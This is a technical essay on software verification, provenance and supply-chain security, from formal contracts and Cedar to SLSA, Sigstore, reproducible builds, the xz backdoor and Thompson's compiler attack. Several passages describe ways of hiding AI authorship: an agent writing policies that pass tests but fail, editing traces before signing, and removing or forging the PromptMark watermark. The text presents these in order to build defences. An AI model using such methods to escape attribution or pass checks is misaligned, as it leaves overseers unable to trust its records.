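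A safety property is one that can only fail at a definite moment. Abadi and Lamport prove a rule for combining contracts that requires each guarantee to outlast its assumption. The rule is easiest to apply when the assumptions are safety properties. A promise that something will eventually happen needs more care. If the upload component deletes a temporary file once storage confirms receipt, and storage confirms receipt once the file is gone, the photo service's disk will slowly fill up. To prevent this, one of them has to act without waiting for the other.

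Contracts also don't protect a system from anything they leave out, such as delays. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage of October 2025, which began in the system that keeps the network address of a widely used database up to date. One component drew up plans for directing traffic, and several copies of a second component, called Enactors, applied them. An Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One Enactor ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached the database's main address, another had applied a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its older one. The faster Enactor's clean-up process then deleted the older plan, which left the database with no address.

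Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., but then a resource problem appeared. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its claims on so many of them at once that renewals timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. That part of the recovery took three more hours.

AWS does not describe these components as formally verified, but a proof that every Enactor checks its plan before starting would have held for the slow one too. A contract can cover timing. *Pacti* (2023) defines contracts over any variable in a system, including ones unrelated to its function. But the designers have to think of including timing, and this failure required an unlikely coincidence.

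In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in three such systems and found 16. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network, three in the verification tools, and two in specifications. In one system, the proved algorithm required a reliable network, but the servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. As a result, some users could see a reply without the message it answered.

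De Moura's claim therefore holds for the properties that the contracts cover, provided that something guarantees every assumption and no promise depends on itself. He proposes verifying the underlying layers too, which would have exposed the false assumption about the network but would not correct an incomplete specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with a list of what has been proved and what is assumed.

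### The arithmetic of components

De Moura also argues that the advantage of verified components over tested ones grows faster than the system does. The usual argument for this counts pairs. If any two components might interact badly, a system of $n$ components has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs to check. Twenty components have 190 pairs and forty have 780, so doubling the system roughly quadruples the work. With one contract per component, the number of contracts only rises from 20 to 40.

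The comparison overstates the advantage of contracts in two ways. First, it leaves out the checks needed wherever one component uses another, to confirm that the guarantee of the component being used satisfies the assumption of the one using it. If each component uses three others, that adds 60 checks for twenty components and 120 for forty. These checks only double when the number of components doubles, but if every component used every other, they would grow as fast as the number of pairs. Second, the comparison counts every pair of components, although in a well-designed system most pairs never interact directly.

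Neither count covers problems that arise only when more than two components run together. Suppose twenty components share a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and each is guaranteed to work if it has one gigabyte. All 190 pairs would pass a test, since any two need only two gigabytes, but the full system needs 20. Twenty components form 1,140 groups of three and forty form 9,880, so testing larger groups soon becomes impractical. If someone wrote down the memory requirements, adding them up and checking the total against a contract for the whole machine would reveal the problem.

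The count is also reliable only if people know which components depend on which. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 3,969 stages of public data pipelines, and 54% relied on some local code missing from their declarations. Contracts can also differ enormously in length, and changing one may mean rechecking every component that relies on it.

### Cedar

Cedar is a working product with this kind of design. Its developers wrote two versions of the engine that applies its policies, a simple model in Lean and production code in Rust that includes optimisations and helpful error messages. For the parts that both cover, the model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 11,579.

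Disselkoen and colleagues proved several properties of the model, including that it denies a request if any rule forbids it or if no rule permits it. The validator checks policies before anyone uses them, and the researchers also proved that evaluating a policy it accepts never causes a type error, such as asking whether one user is less than another. The proofs cover all possible inputs but apply only to the model. They took 5,714 lines, and the work uncovered four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever.

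The team uses differential testing to check that the production code matches the model. A program generates millions of policies and requests, runs both versions on them and compares the answers. The two versions agreed on the inputs tried, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that the production code denies forbidden requests. For parts without a model, such as the 4,114-line parser that reads policies, the team tests general properties directly, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

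Differential testing found ten bugs, and the other tests found eleven. A disagreement between versions does not show which one is wrong. In one case the model was wrong because it rejected a valid internet address. When the versions measured the length of text differently, the team decided the feature was confusing and dropped it.

The tests also missed at least nine bugs. One was in the production code for "in", the operation that determines whether a user belongs to a group. Suppose one random input in a billion triggers a bug. Ten million independent inputs would then miss it with probability

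$$(1-10^{-9})^{10^7} \approx 0.99.$$

Repeating this daily with new inputs would probably find the bug within a year. But the generator produced only policies with correct syntax, so however long it ran, it could not find parser crashes on malformed ones.

The team could have avoided this gap by writing the production version in Lean too and proving that it matched the model. They decided against this because few developers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries. Lean also compiles to C, so a bug in its compiler could have introduced the memory errors that Rust prevents.

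The Cedar team releases a new version only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. Keeping them up to date takes continuing work. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that adding support for dates to the model and its proofs took 26 working days, while adding a feature for labelling items took one. But if an agent rewrites the Rust code to make it faster, the intended behaviour stays the same, so the proofs about the model still apply and computers can rerun the comparison between the code and the model without new proof work.

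A correct engine will still apply a bad policy. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an AI agent may write a policy that passes the existing tests but fails on real requests. Torlak's tools address this by checking, for example, whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. If an agent tidied up the photo service's rules, a developer could use this check to confirm that nobody had gained or lost access. Torlak proved in Lean that these checks are correct, assuming the external solver they use gives correct answers.

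### Reusing evidence after a change

Dividing a system saves little if every change means repeating every check. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set out when a team can safely keep an earlier result. In their scheme, each check produces a signed record, and a release gate accepts the record for a new version only under these conditions:

- A signer whom the policy authorises for that check signed it.
- The check's own rules, including its declared dependencies and permitted signers, are the same as before.
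- The system's intended use, setting and risk tier are the same.
- The hash of every declared dependency matches the new version.
- The record has not expired.
- The result was a pass.

The gate blocks a release if any mandatory check lacks a valid record. A separate program, the planner, decides which checks to rerun, but the gate does not rely on its decisions. A faulty planner can therefore cause delays or wasted work but cannot get an unchecked version released.

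The researchers tried nine ways to get past the gate, such as editing a failed result, presenting results for an old dataset, and having the model's own developers sign its test. The gate stopped eight of them. A simpler gate that only verified signatures and checked for missing records or an outdated policy stopped three, and a gate that trusted the planner stopped one.

All three gates missed a change to something that the check's declaration had left out. If $D^*(k)$ is everything that can affect the result of check $k$, and $D(k)$ is what its declaration lists, reuse is safe only if

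$$D^*(k) \subseteq D(k).$$

The gate compares hashes only for the items in $D(k)$, so it cannot detect a change to anything else. Even if $D(k)$ is complete, the check must give the same result for the same inputs.

To find out how often declarations are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control. This tool divides the preparation and testing of an AI model into stages and reruns a stage only if a declared dependency has changed. The researchers treated each stage's output as evidence and compared five rules for deciding what to rerun. They counted a result as stale if the stage's code or settings had changed since it ran. Their analysis can miss dependencies, so the true rates may be higher.

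| What the rule reruns | Share of stages rerun | Changes with a stale result | The same, also counting changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stages with a changed declared dependency | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, plus stages whose imported code changed | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus Python stages when installed software changed | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
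| Stages with a changed declared dependency, or everything if a changed file is undeclared | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A program can find imported code automatically, and adding that code to the declarations removed most of the stale results for very little extra work. Rerunning everything after an unexplained change took twice as many reruns as declaring both imports and installed software, and was no safer.

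A stale result can still be correct. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes would plausibly have altered the output. That suggests a misleading result in about 1.2% of changes. Stages that evaluate a model had the highest share of stale results, at 4.9% of the results they reused, and people use those results to decide whether to release the model.

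In January 2024, someone changed one line in a script used by the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. The script measures how evenly the office's model values different properties. The pipeline did not list the script as a dependency, so the pipeline tool would have reused the old statistics. Stale results turned up in 83 of the 264 changes made before the maintainers added the scripts to the dependency list in August 2024, and in none of the 141 changes made afterward.

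Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also ran their full gate on the pipelines' histories. It released all 1,237 changes in which the replay had found a stale result, because every declared dependency matched. Many of these repositories are course or personal projects, so results at companies may differ. The gate adds little delay, about 42 millionths of a second per record.

A team can look for missing dependencies by rerunning a random share $r$ of the checks whose results it would otherwise reuse. If a missing dependency affects $n$ releases, the chance of overlooking it every time is $(1-r)^n$. When $r$ is 10%, that chance is still 48% after seven releases. In the replay, rerunning 10% of reused stages and adding each missing dependency once it was found cut the number of changes with stale results by at most 22%. Automatically adding imported code to the dependencies from the start cut it by 87%.

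## Recording who or what made a change and how it was built

People wrote the dependency lists in those pipelines by hand, and many were incomplete. A build service can instead record what it uses as it goes and sign that record. A signature without this provenance shows much less. For example, the developers of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, sign the packaged programs they distribute. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains that this signature shows that a package went through the official release process, but not how it was built or from which source.

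### The photo service's record

Suppose the agent at the photo service has finished the decompression routine and one of the developer's colleagues has approved it. A full record of the change has five parts, shown here with shortened hashes.

| Record | Main fields, with example values | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | Hash of all files: `7b1e`; previous commit: `c04a`; author: album-agent; message: "Accept compressed albums" | The developer |
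| Approval | Commit: `4e1c`; decision: approved; reviewer: the colleague; time: 14:05 | The code host |
| Build attestation | Artifact: `a93f`; source: main repository, commit `4e1c`; build instructions: `release.yml`; builder: the hosted build service | The build service |
| SBOM | Artifact: `a93f`; component: archive-reader; version: 2.3.1; supplier; licence: MIT; hash: `58d2` | The build service |
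| Log entry | Hash of the build attestation; its signature; the signer's certificate; position in the log | The log's operator, who signs the state of the whole log |

The approval and the build attestation both include the commit hash `4e1c`, so a reader can confirm that the service built the version the colleague approved. If the approval identified only the pull request, the author could get a harmless version approved and then add code to the pull request.

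Git, the tool that most developers use to track versions, computes each commit's identifier from the commit's contents and the previous commit's identifier. Altering an old commit therefore changes the identifiers of all later ones. But anyone can type any name in the author field. If a commit is signed, the signature shows only whose key signed it.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components an artifact contains. If someone finds a flaw in archive-reader 2.3.1, the photo service can search its SBOMs to see which programs include that version. The build attestation can't replace this list. According to SLSA, a widely used specification for protecting software between its source and its users, build services list dependencies in provenance only on a best-effort basis and need not give their versions or licences.

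### How an attestation works

The approval, the build attestation and the SBOM can all use one format, the in-toto statement. It has four fields:

- `_type` gives the version of the format.
- `subject` lists the artifacts that the statement is about, with their hashes.
- `predicateType` gives the kind of claim, such as build provenance or an SBOM.
- `predicate` holds the claim itself.

The build service fills in the fields, signs them together, and puts the statement and signature in an envelope. To check the statement, a program hashes the file it received, looks for that hash in `subject`, and verifies the signature. It then checks whether this signer is allowed to make this kind of claim, and compares the claim with what the photo service expects.

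The last comparison, between the repository named in the provenance and the expected one, is easy to leave out. An attacker could copy the photo service's code to another repository, add a back door and build the altered copy on the same hosted service. The hash and signature would both be valid, and the provenance would accurately name the attacker's repository. The check would reject the altered copy only if someone had written down which repository to expect.

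The comparison also makes one kind of forgery harmless. An attacker can run a malicious build whose record falsely lists the photo service's genuine file, `a93f`, as its output. SLSA does not prevent this because the record would still list the wrong source, so a verifier would reject it.

in-toto also lets a project's owner sign a policy that lists the steps of a build, who may carry out each one, and which files pass from one to the next. Pogorelec (2026), in *Witness*, describes an open-source tool that signs each step and fails any artifact that breaks such a policy. This can catch a file that changes between steps. If the tests ran on `a93f` and the release step uploaded `b22c`, the record of each step would be accurate, but the hashes would not match.

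### Signing without keeping a key

Anyone who steals a signing key can use it until the owner notices. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids this by creating a key for a single use. Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* made this the default for users who don't supply a key of their own. It works as follows:

1. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a signed token with the signer's identity. A build service can get a token that identifies the job it is running.
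3. The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the identity and expires after ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. The tool sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.

The certificate will have expired long before most people check the signature. They can still rely on the signature if a trusted timestamp shows that it was made within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. They also have to check that the certificate names the right identity, since anyone with an email account can get one.

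This moves trust from a key file to the login provider, Fulcio, the timestamp and the log. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can still sign in her name. But NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* points out that verifiers expect every such signature to be in Rekor, so the attacker can't use one and keep it hidden. The developer can find it if she checks the log.

Coding agents create a similar problem without any theft. An agent that runs on a developer's computer with her login can get a certificate in her name, and the signature on a commit will look the same whether she or the agent made it. To tell their commits apart, the company has to give the agent its own account and keep it from using hers.

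### Why a log entry stays cheap to check

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can only add to, and everyone should see the same list. Log operators use a hash tree so that people can check one entry without downloading the whole list.

Suppose the log has eight entries and the photo service's is the third. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. The operator signs the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: $h_4$ for the fourth entry, $h_{12}$ for the first pair and $h_{5678}$ for the last four entries. The photo service hashes its own entry to get $h_3$ and computes

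$$r = H\big(H(h_{12},\,H(h_3,h_4)),\,h_{5678}\big).$$

If $r$ equals the signed root, the entry is in the log, because it isn't feasible to find other hashes that would give the same root for a missing entry.

Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of $n$ entries needs a proof of $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes. With 32-byte hashes, a proof for a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, according to Quipu-Log, a small logging project. A billion entries need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. If coding agents made the log ten times longer, each proof would grow by only three or four hashes.

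Small proofs can use a lot of bandwidth if people have to check them constantly. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* considers a messaging service with a billion users, where each user checks a 960-byte proof of their own key in every new version of the log. With 10,000 key changes a day, the service would have to send 111 gigabytes per second. A company that checks a software package only once, on receipt, doesn't have this problem.

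Watching for false entries takes more work, because a developer who wants to know whether anyone has signed in her name needs someone to check every new entry. That work grows in proportion to the log. The second version of Rekor makes this easier by starting a new log each year and storing entries in static files that people can download in bulk.

The operator could also show the photo service one version of the log and everyone else another. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* notes that signing each root makes such misconduct undeniable, but someone has to compare the roots to discover it. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, the new version has built-in witnessing, in which independent parties confirm that the log has only grown and also sign the root. None of this shows that an entry is true, so a false attestation can remain in the log with a valid proof.

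### What each SLSA level stops

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out how much a provenance record can establish. Its build track covers the steps from source code to artifact, and its source track covers how changes enter the source code.

| Level | Main requirement | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit; the record is easy to forge |
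| Build 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the provenance | Replacing the artifact after the build |
| Build 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build, such as one build swapping another's source files |
| Source 1 | The code is under version control | Confusion about which version is which, but no particular attack |
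| Source 2 | The code host preserves the history and records who made each change | Erasing a malicious commit after releasing it, or moving a release label to other code |
| Source 3 | The code host continuously enforces the organisation's own rules | Skipping required tests |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | One person adding malicious code alone |

Attacks have hit different points in this chain. At Codecov, which makes a tool for measuring tests, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file for users to download. Provenance would have exposed the file because it did not come from the expected build. At SolarWinds, which makes network software, attackers got into the build platform and inserted code during each build. Only the higher build levels make that harder. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the code added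 a commit that redirected funds. A second reviewer might have caught the commit.

SLSA published version 1.2, which added the source track, on 24 November 2025, and it was still the latest version a year later. SLSA's *Current activities* describes two more tracks in draft, one for detecting tampering with the machines that run builds and one for recording how an organisation brings in each dependency. The second would fill a large gap, because an artifact's level does not depend on the level of its dependencies. The photo service's program could reach Build 3 while containing a library with no provenance.

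The levels are more useful together. In a demonstration on SLSA's blog, the release process first checks the commit's source attestation and builds only if the commit has reached Source 3. Without that check, a build could have a perfect record and still include code that someone had secretly added to the repository.

SLSA's Source Level 4 requires at least two people to be involved in a change written by a coding agent, which is more than many teams require. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so if the agent opens the pull request under its own account, two people have to approve it. If a developer submits the agent's work as her own, one other person has to approve it.

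SLSA lets an organisation exempt trusted robots from the requirement that two people review a change before it is merged. Its examples are programs with narrow tasks, such as updating dependencies. It also requires that no one person can influence a trusted robot's identity or code. A general coding agent fits this exception poorly, because whoever writes its instructions largely decides what it produces. SLSA's analysis of attacks recommends ignoring the robot and still requiring two people.

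Even at Source 4, two people can conspire, an author can disguise a malicious change, and a reviewer can approve without reading. SLSA lists these as threats it does not address. Signing an approval does not stop a reviewer from approving without reading, which is probably the most common of the three given how many changes go through with little or no human attention.

### What an AI-assisted change adds

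None of the five records in the photo service's example has a field for the model. The TODO Group, a network of people who manage open-source work at companies, imagines an auditor who asks about an agent's change months after the merge. The auditor wants to know which model and tools were involved, what instructions they had, which checks ran and who approved the result. Rerunning the agent would not settle this, since the same prompt can produce different code. The photo service has to write the answers down at the time:

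- the model's name and exact version
- the developer's request and the standing instructions that the agent loaded
- the tools the agent could use and the commands it ran
- the agent's own account, and the person who started it
- the people who approved the final commit

The simplest way to record some of this is a commit trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by" followed by the agent's name. It takes little effort to add and stays with the code. But the developer can delete it or name a different model before she signs the commit, and her signature then protects the false version from later changes.

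An agent trace is a log of a coding session that includes the prompts, the model's replies, the commands and the edits. A reviewer could use it to see why the agent chose archive-reader over another library. Most traces come from a program on the developer's computer, so the developer or the agent could edit the file before anyone signs it. A trace can also omit what happened outside the program, such as the developer copying code from another chatbot.

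OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that its developers demonstrated to the TODO Group in June 2026, records the development process as it runs. It turns a request in ordinary language into a specification with machine-checkable criteria, writes the code and runs the checks. If they pass, it generates a signed attestation using in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. The project calls the attestation's contents an AI bill of materials. A set number of people from an approved list must agree before the change can merge, and nobody can merge their own change. The agent's instructions are kept in a file with its own version history, so people can review changes to them too. The attestations are stored with the repository, and people can check them offline.

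Two weaknesses can arise before the record is signed. OpenFab generates both the code and the criteria for checking it, so if the criteria were weak, the record would accurately describe a poor check. Whoever controls the machine that runs OpenFab could also give it a false model name. The TODO Group treats OpenFab as one example and says the scope and format of such records are still open questions.

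Another approach aims to stop the operator from rewriting the record. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, built a tool that saves each prompt and the edit it led to, publishes them on a file-sharing network, and puts their hash on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can verify that the record existed by a certain time and that nobody has since altered, reordered or silently deleted it. Santos states that the operator can still invent a prompt and an edit before recording them.

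The cost is modest but uncertain. Santos's modeled cost is 0.18 to 0.35 cents per change, but the last of 14 entries on a test network used fees worth about 30 cents. The system has only one user so far. For timestamps alone, Santos recommends existing free services such as Rekor, which he considers cheaper and more mature. A blockchain seems worth using only if other programs on it need to act on the record, and Santos has not yet built the part that would let them do so.

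All four methods protect the record from the moment someone signs it, so it matters most who could change it before then. SLSA handles the same problem at Build 2 by having the build service, rather than the developer, write the provenance. A company could similarly run its coding agents on a hosted service, with a separate program recording the model, instructions and commands where neither the agent nor the developer can edit them. The model's provider could also sign each reply. People could still lie to the agent or work outside it, but they could no longer secretly change the record of what it had done.

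### Detecting AI authorship afterwards

Records depend on people's cooperation, so some researchers try to recognise AI-written code from the code itself. One method is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the tool adds as it writes. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) describes one that works through instructions alone, so a company can use it with a commercial model whose inner workings it can't access. A secret key selects a set of "green" letters from those that most often begin names in human-written code. The tool instructs the model to choose names and comments that start with green letters, and tries again if the pattern is too weak or the code fails its tests.

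The detector counts how many of the $N$ names and comments start with a green letter. If a share $\gamma$ of those in human code do so, the probability of finding at least $I$ by chance is

$$p = \sum_{i=I}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\gamma^{i}(1-\gamma)^{N-i}.$$

For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.55 and 17 of 20 names are green, $p$ is about 0.005. This is good evidence of a watermark, but a company that scanned 10,000 unmarked files at that threshold would get about 50 false alarms.

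Fahad and colleagues tested the method on short Python exercises, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. When set to flag 1% of unmarked programs, the detector found between 64% and 97% of the marked ones, depending on the model and the set of exercises. They also measured the chance that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 would be guessing. This chance was 0.98 for untouched code, 0.95 after they removed comments, and 0.71 after they had another AI model paraphrase the code and rename variables. An agent that tidies up the photo service's code could accidentally weaken the mark in the same way.

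Forging the watermark is also easier than guessing its 128-bit key, because the green letters come from a pool of at most twelve, which allows no more than 4,096 different sets. Someone with enough marked code could test every set to find the right one, then add the mark to code that the model never wrote. And anyone who wants to hide their use of AI can choose a tool that adds no watermark.

An authorship classifier doesn't require support from the tool that wrote the code. It looks for stylistic habits, such as how the author names variables, writes comments and nests loops. Those habits change with each new model and with a company's style rules, so a classifier's accuracy on last year's models doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on this year's. Much code also has no single author, because developers and agents edit each other's work.

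A classifier's "human" labels become less reliable as AI writes more of the code. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time about both AI and human code, and AI wrote 750 of a company's last 1,000 changes. It would label 300 changes as human, but AI would have written 75 of those, or a quarter. That is too unreliable for deciding which changes can skip extra review. Detection could still help audit the records. If one team's commits never mention an agent but the classifier flags nearly all of them, someone should ask the team how it writes its code.

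### The privacy cost of storing prompts

More detailed records can reveal more confidential information. A developer may paste a customer's details or a password into a prompt while debugging, and prompts often describe unannounced products. Santos's tool makes its records public by default, and nobody can reliably withdraw them. He says anyone using it for real work would need to scan records for secrets before publishing them, which his prototype does not do, and that companies with private code would need to encrypt the records or keep them on a private network.

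A company can instead keep the prompts private and publish only their hashes. A plain hash is risky for a short prompt, because an outsider can guess likely wordings and hash each one until one matches. Adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this. The company can later show the prompt and the number to an auditor, or delete both if the law requires it. After deletion, the hash still shows that a prompt existed, but nobody can check the prompt's wording.

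Prompts also reveal how people work. A manager could use them to see who asks basic questions or works slowly, and developers who expect that may move their conversations to tools that keep no trace. Sigstore's public log creates a similar but smaller problem, because it permanently records the email address of anyone who signs with an email login. SLSA does not require legal names, and a consistent pseudonym is enough to link a person's changes. For most changes, it is probably enough to publish the model version, the agent's account, the approvers and hashes of the instructions, and to keep full traces privately for a limited time.

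### Whether authorship matters once the code has passed its checks

One of SLSA's guiding principles is "Trust code, not individuals". The reason is that code stays the same and can be analysed, while people make mistakes, lose control of their passwords and sometimes act maliciously. By that reasoning, it should not matter whether a person or a model wrote a routine that has passed its checks. This is close to true for a proof, because Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it.

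Most code has only been through tests and some reading, which can miss faults, so a record of who or what wrote it helps a company decide where to look. Suppose the photo service learns that one version of a model often omits the limit on how far a compressed file can expand. If the service has recorded the model version for each change, it can list every change that version wrote and recheck those first, instead of rechecking everything or guessing. The same record shows whether the author and the AI reviewer came from the same model family.

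None of this justifies rejecting code because AI wrote it, or accepting code without careful review because it has no AI label. The label may be missing only because somebody deleted a line from the commit message.

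## Confirming that a binary or a model matches its record

The photo service's build attestation links artifact `a93f` to commit `4e1c`, but the build service is the only source for that link. An attacker who controls the build service can therefore sign a false record. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the SolarWinds attackers left the source repository untouched, and that only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed what they had done. To confirm the record without trusting the build service, someone can repeat the build elsewhere, or the service can build on hardware that produces evidence its operator can't forge.

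### Rebuilding from source

A build is reproducible if it gives the same bits whenever the same source is built in the same specified environment. An outsider could check `a93f` as follows:

1. The photo service gives the outsider the commit, the build instructions and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries.
2. The outsider recreates that environment on a machine that the build service doesn't control.
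3. The outsider runs the build and hashes the result.
4. The outsider compares this hash with the hash of the file that the servers actually run.

Two builds of the same source often differ for trivial reasons, even when nobody has tampered with them. The most common is the date, which many tools write into the files they produce. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) counts 422 documented causes of mismatch, of which 30% involve timestamps and 16% involve paths, such as the name of the folder where the build ran. *SoK* (2025) cites a study of 180 packages that also found mismatches caused by random values, language settings, user names and the order of files. For example, a packaging tool may add files in the order the disk lists them, which can vary between machines.

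Developers can fix most of these differences by setting a standard date, sorting the files and using relative paths. Digital signatures are harder to reproduce because common signature methods use a fresh random number each time. Phone firmware, for example, may contain a start-up program that the manufacturer signs during the build. Hugenroth and colleagues warn that making the random number predictable can leak the private key.

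If the hashes match, an attacker who tampered with the first build must have tampered with the second in the same way. Each further rebuilder makes such matching tampering less likely, but only if the rebuilders are independent. Three companies that rent machines from one cloud provider could all be running the same compromised system. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since it may come from an attack on either build or from a harmless difference in timestamps.

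### How much software can be rebuilt

In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now keeps a new package out of its next release if nobody can reproduce it, and also blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. That month, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, rebuilders had reproduced 98.29% of the packages that run on any type of processor, and 414 packages still failed.

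Debian also runs a stress test, which builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Reproducible Builds, the project behind both tests, lists 95.4% of packages as identical and 3.3% as different on the most common type of processor. Gevers (2026) explains in *Re: bits from the release team* that the other test tries to reproduce the exact files people download, which the stress test doesn't check. Only the test of the downloaded files can expose a compromised build server, though some developers consider it easier to pass.

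Nix, a package manager that records every input to a build, reaches similar rates. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that 69% to 91% of Nix packages were reproducible from 2017 to 2023. The rate reached 93% in 2024, according to the June report from Reproducible Builds (2026).

A build can also stop being reproducible when files it needs disappear. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that were all reproducible when F-Droid, an open-source app store, published them. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those were identical to the originals, so they confirmed about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A company that wants to be able to check a release five years later should therefore keep copies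 of its dependencies and build tools.

The rates are much lower on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, including many that AI systems use. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 popular releases with two automated tools, Google's OSS Rebuild and Oracle's macaron. It excluded another 1,731 releases that contain compiled code, which neither tool can rebuild. Two of the paper's four researchers work at Oracle.

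| Result | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that the tool could rebuild | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Rebuilt releases identical to the published file | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Rebuilt releases whose Python source matched the published file | 83.9% | 93.8% |
| Source-matched releases that the researchers judged equivalent | 60.2% | 78.9% |

Many of the differences were in a small file that names the tool that built the package and its version. A second file lists the hashes of the others, so one changed line produces two mismatches. Dietrich and White wrote a program that removes such harmless differences before comparing. If $N$ is the clean-up step, it accepts two packages $a$ and $b$ when

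$$N(a) = N(b).$$

With OSS Rebuild, this raises the share of the 10,449 releases that a rebuild can confirm from about 11% to roughly 42%. But $N$ becomes part of the trusted base, because an attacker could hide a change in anything it ignores. To guard against this, the program lists the rules it applied and ignores the build tool's name only if it recognises that name.

Identifying the source was sometimes harder than building it. For one release of freezegun, a testing library, macaron took the commit from the signed provenance. That commit had started the release process, but a later one had changed the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2. Macaron's developers have since fixed the problem. Computing time was a smaller obstacle, since one desktop-class machine ran both tools on all the releases in about 24 days, or roughly three minutes per release.

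Google's public service OSS Rebuild works out how to build a package from the published files and rebuilds it. It removes unstable details, such as archive compression, before comparing the two versions (Willison, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). If they match, Google publishes the build instructions and an attestation. Package authors don't have to do anything, and sceptical users can run the instructions themselves. But OSS Rebuild covers only the most popular Python, JavaScript and Rust packages, which may not include the photo service's archive-reader.

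### The xz backdoor

A rebuild can match and still contain malicious code if it starts from the wrong source. In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to some Debian machines was using an unusual amount of processing power. He traced this to a backdoor in xz, a compression library. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that one part of the backdoor was in the release archives (the source files the project publishes for others to build from) but not in its public repository.

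An attacker who had become a maintainer of xz added a script to its release archive that activated malicious code hidden among the repository's test files. The script was not in the repository, but that didn't look suspicious because many projects add generated build scripts to their archives. Anyone who built from the archive got the backdoor, and rebuilding from it to check a binary would have reproduced the backdoor with matching hashes.

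To catch this, someone has to compare the archive with the repository as well as the binary with the archive. That's difficult to automate, because most differences are harmless and projects don't always label which commit an archive came from. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes *VCAligner*, a method that matches the archive's contents against the repository's history. Its developers tested it on 2,984 Python packages. Release labels were enough for 85% of them. For the rest, using labels alone would have left people with more than 10.3 million commits to examine, and VCAligner reduced that to under 65,000.

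Hugenroth and colleagues believe that hardware-attested builds would have prevented the xz attack or made it much harder. They would have done so if users had insisted on archives that an attested build had made directly from the repository. The attacker could then have put the script in the repository instead, where other people would have been more likely to see it.

### A backdoor in the compiler

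Suppose several rebuilders agree on `a93f` and its source is genuine. They probably all used the same compiler, which is itself a program that an earlier compiler built. In a lecture published in 1984, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret way in.
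2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the result as the official compiler, and restores the original source.

From then on, the source code of both programs looks clean, but each new compiler inherits the backdoor from the last one. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), the programmer Russ Cox ran Thompson's compiler and showed that the attack works in practice. Ordinary rebuilding can't detect the attack, because everyone who rebuilds with the infected compiler gets the same infected program.

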